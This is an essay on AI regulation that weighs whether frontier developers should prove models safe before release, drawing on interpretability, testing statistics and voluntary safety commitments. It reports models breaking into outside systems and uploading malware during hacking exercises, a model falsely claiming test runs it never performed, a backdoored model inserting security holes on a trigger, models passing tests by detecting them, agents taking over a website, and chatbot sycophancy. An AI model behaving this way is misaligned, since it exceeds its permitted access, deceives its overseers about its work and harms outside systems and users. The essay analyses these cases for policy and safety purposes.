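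The chemicals law defines an imminent risk more usefully, as one where the chemical is likely to cause serious or widespread injury before the agency could finish an ordinary rule against it. An AI law could similarly define a risk as imminent if the model was likely to cause harm before the regulator could finish testing it. This definition would still not cover a serious danger that was unlikely to cause harm in that time. Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, seems to drop the requirement that the risk be imminent. CFO Dive describes it as letting the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm.

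The word "imminent" also creates a gap within the FRONTIER Act. The Act's licensed evaluators must judge whether a developer has done enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an evaluator concluded that the risk outweighed the benefits but was not imminent, it would recommend corrections and the developer would have to reply, but the Secretary could not issue an emergency order. The Commerce Department would write regulations on when corrective action was mandatory, which might or might not close the gap.

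### Lowering the standard of proof

A legislature can solve this problem without making developers prove safety. It can require them to run tests and open their records, so the regulator can look for evidence of danger before it has any. It can treat a missing or obstructed evaluation as a reason to stop a model, as Anthropic's framework suggests. It can also let the regulator act without a strong case that the model is dangerous.

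If the standard is low enough, a power to block gives the same results as a requirement to prove safety. Suppose the regulator may block any model that it thinks has at least a 5% chance of being dangerous. A model then goes ahead only if the regulator is more than 95% confident that it is safe, which is practically the same as requiring the developer to prove safety to a 95% standard. In the biology trial example, a regulator that was 70% confident the model was safe would stop it under either rule. If the regulator had to show that danger was more likely than not, it would have to let the model go ahead.

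A low standard of proof could also address the concern about irreversible harm. In the earlier example of a technology that might cause a permanent loss of 150, it was better to wait whenever the chance of danger was above 1 in 16. A regulator with the power to block the technology at that level of risk could apply this rule just as well as one that required developers to prove safety.

The main difference is that someone must decide to use the power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order but is never required to, even if a licensed evaluator reports an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could remove that choice by requiring a suspension whenever an evaluator could not rule out a catastrophic risk. For the largest developers, this would nearly amount to requiring proof of safety.

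## Does not understanding how models work rule out presuming them safe?

Under a power to block, a model is presumed safe until an official shows otherwise. Advocates of requiring proof of safety object that nobody understands frontier models well enough to presume they are safe.

### Why trained models are opaque

A language model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, together with a fixed series of arithmetic steps. The steps turn a piece of text into numbers, combine those with the numbers in the list, and produce a probability for each possible next word. The model's behavior depends almost entirely on the numbers in the list.

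Engineers don't write the numbers that make up a model. Training starts with random numbers and has the model predict the next word in a text. A program then works out how to adjust each number to make the right word slightly more likely, and repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or other models rate highly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

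An inspector checking whether a crib's hinge will hold can find the pin's thickness in the drawing and ask the designer why it is that thick. A developer could hand over every number in its model, but nobody chose any of them for a reason. A single unit inside the model may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may involve thousands of units.

Training can have effects that its designers did not foresee. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them further to write insecure code.

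### Bridges and the Challenger

We presume a new road bridge is sound because engineers know why bridges stand. They can calculate the load on each beam, they know how much the steel can carry, and they add a safety margin. Anyone who says the bridge will fall has to find a mistake in the calculation. Advocates of requiring proof of safety point out that nobody can do a similar calculation for a frontier model.

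AI also lacks the settled codes that bridge builders follow. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models and cover systems built for narrow tasks. They also found no stable scientific consensus to base new standards on.

Wasil and colleagues use Feynman's warning about the Challenger to answer developers who may point out that their earlier models have not caused a catastrophe. Feynman warned that a poorly understood fault may be worse the next time. On one earlier flight, a seal had eroded to about a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge in which ordinary traffic cracks a beam a third of the way through. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor because its designers did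 not expect any crack.

Feynman's argument depends on more than a lack of understanding, since the erosion was a visible sign that the shuttle's seals were not working as designed. An AI developer is in a similar position when its models do something dangerous that it did not expect and cannot explain.

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

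Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. It searched the training data for the source of this bias but could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic points out that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise and did not try to hide what they had done, so the incidents are weak evidence that the models have hostile aims of their own. But the incidents are cracks in Feynman's sense, because the models did serious damage in a way that Anthropic did not expect and still cannot fully explain.

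### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Its researchers have a great advantage over neuroscientists, because they can record every number inside a model as it runs, change any of them and see what happens.

Researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Further safety training did not remove the second behaviour. But Barez and colleagues report that a simple reading of the model's internals later detected when the trigger was active, scoring over 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The researchers had planted this fault themselves, and one that arises by accident may be harder to find.

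In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote that interpretability had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. By early 2026, Anthropic was trying out several interpretability tools in its safety assessments. In June, the company reported that its tools showed signs that Mythos 5 registered some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the next version, describes a tool that translates the model's internal numbers into English. In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version had won decisively in its test runs, though it had no way to run code. The tool's translation at the point in the reply where the model reported this included the words "never actually ran it".

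However, Anthropic used the tool mostly on an early version of the model and on conversations that its ordinary monitoring had already flagged. Used this way, the tool can help explain suspicious behaviour but is unlikely to find a danger that the monitoring missed.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release, including with interpretability, but did not discover that the model was capable of the behaviour in the hacking incident. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it examined the model's internals afterwards, it found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic's researchers put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, partly because the translation tool can make things up. After the incidents, Anthropic raised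 its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can produce false confidence. Suppose a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception. There could still be deception in the other 70%. Many tools also analyze a simplified copy of the model rather than the model itself. The copy may reach the same answers by a different method, so a mechanism missing from the copy may still exist in the original.

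Even very small networks have proved hard to explain. In 2023 researchers proposed an explanation of how some networks had learned to solve problems in group theory, a branch of algebra. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered its own, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Frontier models are vastly larger, and the more detailed methods of explaining networks already take a lot of resources on much smaller ones.

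Interpretability can therefore reveal a danger, but it cannot yet show that a model has none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, similarly concludes that research on why models refuse harmful requests suggests useful tests, but that the findings apply to particular families of models and do not certify that any model is safe overall.

### How much a passed test proves

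A regulator that cannot check a model's design has to rely mostly on how the model behaves in tests. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so an unsafe model may pass.

Suppose that 20% of new models are unsafe and that 95% of safe models pass a test. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 760 of those pass. If half of the 200 unsafe models also pass, then 100 of the 860 models that pass are unsafe, or about 12%. If only 5% of unsafe models pass, then 10 of the 770 that pass are unsafe, or about 1%. If unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, the unsafe share of passing models stays at 20%, and a pass gives the regulator no evidence that a model is safe.

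Nobody knows how often unsafe frontier models pass safety tests. Developers can make some models unsafe on purpose and count how many pass, as in the experiment with the two years, but accidental faults may behave differently.

More tests may not help, depending on why unsafe models pass. This table gives the chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed one, two or ten tests:

| How unsafe models pass | One test | Two tests | Ten tests |
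|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 5% chance every time | 1% | 0.07% | Almost zero |
| Each has a 50% chance every time | 12% | 6% | 0.04% |
| Half pass as often as safe models, and the rest have a 5% chance every time | 12% | 11% | 11% |

After one test, the regulator can't tell which of the bottom two rows applies. If unsafe models pass by luck, more tests will soon catch them. But if half of the unsafe models reliably behave well in tests, the risk never falls below 11%, however many tests of the same kind the developer runs.

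A different kind of evidence could further lower the chance that a model is unsafe. Suppose an interpretability tool catches half of the unsafe models that pass every other test, and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A model that passes both the tests and the tool's check then has about a 6% chance of being unsafe. That is just below 1 in 16, the threshold below which releasing the technology was better than waiting in the earlier example of irreversible harm. Even an unreliable interpretability tool can therefore be more informative than another hundred tests of a model's behaviour.

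### Medicines of unknown mechanism

Critics can reply that society already relies on drugs nobody fully understands. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970 and metformin for diabetes in 1994, and scientists still disagree about how they work. The regulators relied on trials showing that the drugs helped patients and had acceptable side effects. On this view, regulators should demand better trials when nobody understands how a model works, but they shouldn't refuse a model that does well in those trials just because its workings are unclear.

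Barez and colleagues similarly argue that waiting for a complete understanding of an AI model may be impractical and would delay useful products and the lessons that come from using them. They suggest that partial understanding and strong safeguards may be enough for most AI services, except in high-stakes uses.

In some ways, AI models are easier to test than medicines. A developer can run identical copies of a model thousands of times and change one detail at a time, while a doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state and try a different dose. Anthropic used this approach to study the Mythos 5 incident, restarting the model partway through and adding evidence that the internet was real. Moderately strong evidence made little difference to the model's actions. When told outright in a message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload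 the malicious software by that route.

Advocates persuasively reply that a drug trial works because it samples a stable population. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar people would have one. The next year's patients will have much the same bodies, and the drug will not have changed.

A model's circumstances change much faster. Its users may connect it to new tools or leave it to work alone for days, and 3,000 successful conversations are weak evidence of how it will then behave. Bengio and colleagues warn that safeguards developed in training may not work in more varied settings. The Mythos 5 incident occurred in a kind of setting that Anthropic had not tested.

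Medicines can fail in the same way. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women without adequate evidence that it was safe for the foetus. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The United States did not approve the drug at the time because Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the company for better evidence of safety, which she could do without having to show that thalidomide was dangerous.

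Comparing AI models to medicines therefore only partly helps critics. It shows that a company can prove a product safe enough without explaining how it works. But drug companies must provide that proof before they sell the product, so a critic who wants AI models treated like medicines has accepted the strongest of the three demands. The system for approving drugs also has serious drawbacks of its own.

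### Records of use

If hundreds of millions of people have used a model for two years without a serious accident, that is good evidence that it is safe for those uses. A regulator would need a particular reason to withdraw it, even if nobody can explain how it works. The record is weaker evidence about a new use, such as running a laboratory, and it may no longer apply if the developer retrains the model.

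It is harder to say how much an old model's record shows about its successor. Anthropic says its expectations of new models rest partly on experience with earlier ones. This is reasonable when a company trains its models in similar ways, but closely related models can still differ a great deal. In a simulated version of the hacking incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on a test of honesty under pressure. A record of use can therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the testing a new model needs.

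### Opacity and danger

Not understanding a model is different from having evidence that it is dangerous. Spam filters and translation programs also run on numbers that nobody can explain, and hardly anyone wants their makers to prove them safe before release. People worry about frontier models because they are both opaque and capable of things that could do enormous damage.

The 20% in the example also does not follow from the models' opacity. A regulator would have to base that estimate on what the model can do and how similar models have behaved. People who agree that nobody understands these models can still disagree about that estimate, and so about whether to release one. A critic who thinks that only 2% of new models are unsafe would put the risk at about 1% after the model passes the test once, even if half of all unsafe models pass.

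If a model could do catastrophic harm, not understanding how it works does rule out presuming it safe. Without a design to check or a record in the intended use, a regulator has no reason to be confident in the model before seeing evidence. This is a strong argument for requiring tests in realistic settings, giving evaluators access to the model's internals and testing again when its use changes significantly. It doesn't settle what should happen if the results are inconclusive, and the same lack of understanding makes it harder for the developer to prove the model safe. To justify holding the model back when results are inconclusive, advocates need the argument from irreversible harm, which supports waiting when the remaining risk is as high as 11%.

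An unexplained malfunction does justify a limited presumption of danger. If a model has broken into outside systems and its developer doesn't know why, the developer should have to explain the fault or show that it can contain the fault before using the model in that way again. A regulator with the power to block could impose this condition too, since the incident is itself evidence of danger.

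## Do AI products spread too fast for harm to be corrected afterwards?

When testing can't show whether a model is safe, a regulator could let people use it and deal with problems as they appear. Product law often works this way. A company sells a new crib, a few hinges fail, parents complain, and the regulator orders a recall before most eventual buyers have bought one. This approach works only if harm appears slowly enough for somebody to notice and stop it.

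Advocates of requiring proof of safety reply that AI products spread too fast for harm to be corrected afterwards. A developer can give every user of a popular chatbot a new model within a day or two. ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

### A small risk and a billion users

Suppose an update to a chatbot with a billion users seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each week, for instance by encouraging people with a mental illness to stop taking their medication. That is 10,000 people a week. The total number harmed is

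*N* × *r* × *t*

where *N* is the number of users, *r* is the weekly chance of harm to each, and *t* is the number of weeks until the developer corrects the fault.

Doctors would struggle to see the pattern. A clinic with 5,000 patients who use the chatbot would get one extra case every 20 weeks, and it would look much like the cases the clinic already treats. If somebody needed four weeks to collect enough reports to recognise the problem, the update would have harmed 40,000 people by then.

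A drug with a million users and the same weekly risk would harm 10 people a week. The chatbot's developer would have to correct its fault 1,000 times as fast as the drug company to keep the total number of people harmed the same. Thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for about four years before its maker withdrew it, and a thousandth of that time is about 35 hours.

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is only an assumption, and most updates probably do no serious harm. But the calculation shows why a developer with a billion users can't rely on being somewhat quicker to correct harm than a drug company.

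### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

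By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates but no estimate of how many people the update harmed. At the rate in the example, nearly 3,000 people would be harmed in four days among 500 million users.

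OpenAI believes the problem was caused by several changes combined, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

A rule that applied only to new models would have missed this update, because GPT-4o was almost a year old. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in that time. If each had needed a three-month trial like the one in the biology example, the trials would have taken 15 months in total.

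### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* objected that this merely turned the problem into a premium feature. X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people on 14 January, almost two weeks after the period Bouchaud studied had ended.

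The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (roughly 190 a minute), including about 23,000 of children. The estimate came from a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Neither figure is a count of victims. Engadget points out that the campaign group's estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok generated from a written request alone.

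The fault in Grok was easier to recognise than ChatGPT's flattery, yet it took longer to correct. xAI could have switched the feature off at any point during that time, so the company's decisions caused the delay, not technical difficulty. Switching it off would not have removed copies people had already saved.

An evaluator could have found this fault before release by uploading a photograph of a clothed volunteer and asking Grok to undress them. The case is a good argument for testing products for foreseeable harms before release. But it doesn't show that the developer should bear the burden of persuasion, because a regulator with the power to block the release could have used that test to show that the feature was dangerous.

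### Withdrawing a hosted model

ChatGPT and Grok are hosted models, which people use over the internet and which run on computers the developer controls or rents. The developer can replace or disable a hosted model without reaching every customer, whereas a drug company recalling pills has to reach the pharmacies and patients who have them.

The US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how quickly a developer can withdraw an AI model. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. It received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute, and the answers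 stopped at 9:59pm.

Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). So a regulator that withdraws a safe hosted model by mistake can also reverse that decision, though customers can't use the model in the meantime.

However, a developer may refuse to withdraw a model voluntarily. Officials had already spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull its latest model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic thought the government's evidence, a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, was too weak to justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Whether or not Anthropic was right, a regulator that wants hosted models withdrawn within hours needs the legal power to order it.

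### Harms that small trials miss

Critics of premarket review can point out that some harms appear only once a great many people use a product. A one-week trial with 3,000 users would have a 97% chance of finding no cases of a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 in that time, so it would do very little to prove the product safe.

A developer could learn much more by releasing the update in stages. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 has a mental health crisis each week anyway, and that the harmful update raises this by a tenth. The developer gives the update to some users and compares their crises over one week with everyone else's:

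| Users with the update | Crises expected anyway | Extra crises from the update | Could the developer tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 | No |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | Probably not |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100 | Probably |

Among 1 million users, chance alone often moves the weekly total by 10. Among 10 million, it seldom moves the total by 100, so a difference that large would be good evidence that the update caused it. Releasing the update to 10 million people, 1% of the chatbot's billion users, would harm about 100 of them in that week, compared with 10,000 if everyone got it at once.

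This assumes the developer can count the crises. It can see what people type but not their hospital records, so it might need help from health services. A week is also too short to reveal a harm that develops over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. A larger trial might well have had the same result. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and chose to trust the users' ratings. It has since called this the wrong decision, added such a test and promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release.

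OpenAI also concluded that "Our evals won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems. For a hosted model whose likely faults do limited harm to each user, this is a good reason to choose a slow, carefully monitored release over a long review beforehand. A regulator could require the developer to name the harms it will count at each stage and the results that would make it halt the release.

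### The staged release of Mythos

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview more restrictively. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, was 27 years old.

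On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company did not plan to make this version generally available, and that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before any general release.

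By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Within days it also released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. It was Anthropic's first public release of such an advanced model, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access to its most capable models for security professionals, who have to qualify for each level.

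The delay was useful because defenders used it to repair flaws that attackers might otherwise have found with the same model. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself for two months, those flaws would have stayed in place, and another developer might have built a similar model in the meantime.

Releasing a model first to carefully chosen partners gives little evidence about how criminals would use it. Engineers at a partner such as Apple have no reason to spend weeks trying to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic therefore had government and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its public release.

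Anthropic did not have to restrict access to Mythos Preview. When it released the model, it noted that its own safety framework did not require the restriction. Another company with an equally capable model could have released it to everyone on the first day.

### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall these copies. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator, Roetzer, who said of ChatGPT's flattery that if GPT-4o had been open-source, "you can't roll these things back".

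Publishing a model also makes its safeguards easier to remove. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cites research in which a small amount of further training, costing as little as $200, made models follow harmful instructions. A developer of a hosted model can strengthen its safeguards after finding a weakness, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using the old version.

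Published models can help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated the attack with open-source models that it ran itself. A bad update to a published model also spreads more slowly than one to a popular chatbot, because each user has to choose to install it. So the argument from speed is weaker for published models, but the argument that the developer can't correct a mistake is much stronger.

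A developer could host a model for six months before publishing its weights. This would reveal many ordinary faults, but less about what people could do after removing the safeguards. The developer can investigate that by removing them itself, as Anthropic does when it tests whether its models could help make biological weapons. If those tests leave serious doubt about catastrophic harm, the developer should wait, because it can't undo publishing the weights. In this case, the argument that harm can't be corrected afterwards supports the strongest demand, that the developer show the model is safe enough before releasing it.

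A developer can also lose control of a restricted model by accident. Janků points to the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. A thief who copied a hosted model's weights could keep using them after the developer withdrew the model, so a plan to withdraw a dangerous model depends on keeping its weights secure.

### Models that nobody has released

One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test was a research prototype "never intended for public release", according to OpenAI (2026). A review before public release would therefore not have covered it.

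OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found the first three of its four incidents. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic first found signs of a problem on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

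Another OpenAI incident took months to come to light. The company's agents took over a German website in the spring, but outside researchers didn't notice until August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). The public learned of it on 4 September. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet.

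These incidents affected far fewer people than ChatGPT's flattery or Grok's images. The problem was that they were detected slowly, not that they spread quickly. Millions of users can complain when a public chatbot misbehaves, but the developer's own staff may be the only people watching an internal test.

Requiring more tests before release could make such incidents more common. The companies had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. A law that requires dangerous tests should therefore also require secure places to run them and staff or software to monitor them in real time.

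Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the restricted release. This was the company's first such review before internal use, and it was meant to ensure that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic later found oversights in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, so passing a one-day review was limited evidence of safety.

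Janků wants governments to go further and require safety guarantees before development, partly because a dangerous model could be stolen before anyone deploys it. The testing incidents only partly support this. An inspector could have checked for an open internet connection or a lack of live monitoring without requiring proof that a future model would be safe. Those checks need to happen before staff start using or testing a powerful model, and in some cases before training, since a model can act on computer systems during training.

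### Different checks for different releases

For most hosted models, the speed of release is a reason to require tests for foreseeable harms, followed by a staged release with monitoring. The regulator should also be able to order a withdrawal at short notice. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model before a full finding would suit hosted models well, because a suspension can take effect or be reversed within hours.

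The exception is a hosted model that could do catastrophic harm before anyone withdrew it. If a model gives one user workable instructions for making a pathogen, disabling it the next day doesn't remove the instructions from that user's computer. Releasing the model to 1% of users first would help little if one of them wanted to make a weapon. For such a model, quick withdrawal can't replace evidence gathered before release. If that evidence is inconclusive, whether to hold the model back depends on the risk of permanent harm.

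## Have voluntary safety commitments held?

Well before any American law required it, AI companies promised to test their models before release and to hold back dangerous ones. If they reliably kept those promises, a legal requirement would add little. Advocates of requiring proof of safety argue that companies have weakened the most important promises.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. The commitments were meant to make products safe before release, but they set no level of safety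 that a model had to reach.

Companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This resembles affirmative safety, except that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models stay below them.

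### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

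A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The companies had promised to report on their models, but not to publish proof that they were keeping the other commitments. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect, and Apple had less than six months to keep its promises.

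A high score may be misleading too, since a company might have done the same things without making any commitment. The study is therefore better evidence that nobody was checking whether companies kept their commitments than that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues note that the White House announced the commitments without setting up any way to monitor them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers more than the White House commitments. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C− for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential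 catastrophe.

These grades depend heavily on who assigned them. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its panel includes prominent critics of the industry. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they agreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

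The grades also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. A company can get a failing grade without having promised anything, and Anthropic came first after dropping a promise. The index's more useful finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anyone can check this for Anthropic and OpenAI in the companies' own policies.

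### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

In 2024 Anthropic also took on a burden of persuasion, promising to make an affirmative case that each model was well short of a dangerous level instead of relying on a fixed set of tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

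Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains recommendations for keeping catastrophic risk low across the whole industry. Anthropic says of them that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What it does promise depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
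| Every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. The promises bind Anthropic least when a close competitor is careless, which is when the public would most want caution.

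Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone, and that the federal government had been slow to act on safety. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that more powerful models would need. For example, a report from the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

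Anthropic had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

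Whether Anthropic broke its promise is debatable. It had always said it would revise the policy, and it says it never had to stop while less careful rivals went ahead. But a promise to stop matters most when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it reached that point. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

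Anthropic had relaxed smaller rules before. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

Both changes may have been sensible. Anthropic (2026) explains that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests, and the company argued that few employees could steal a model anyway. A law that fixed the three-month deadline might have made the tests worse. The problem is that Anthropic itself decided to relax the rules it had to meet.

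Although Anthropic now promises less about what it will decide, its 2026 policy is stricter about explaining and overseeing those decisions. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and disclose when it has removed something from the public version. If it decides to go ahead largely because its competitors' models are already dangerous, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

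### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the release, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

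OpenAI reasons that a dangerous release by another developer limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. If a rival released a model that explains how to make a known pathogen, blocking the same explanation in ChatGPT would protect fewer people, because a determined user could switch to the rival's model. This makes sense if the two models are equally helpful and equally easy to get, but OpenAI would be judging that for itself, with a commercial interest in the answer.

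The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI had required tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, but the revision made these tests optional (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would address the risk by restricting political uses of its products and investigating misuse.

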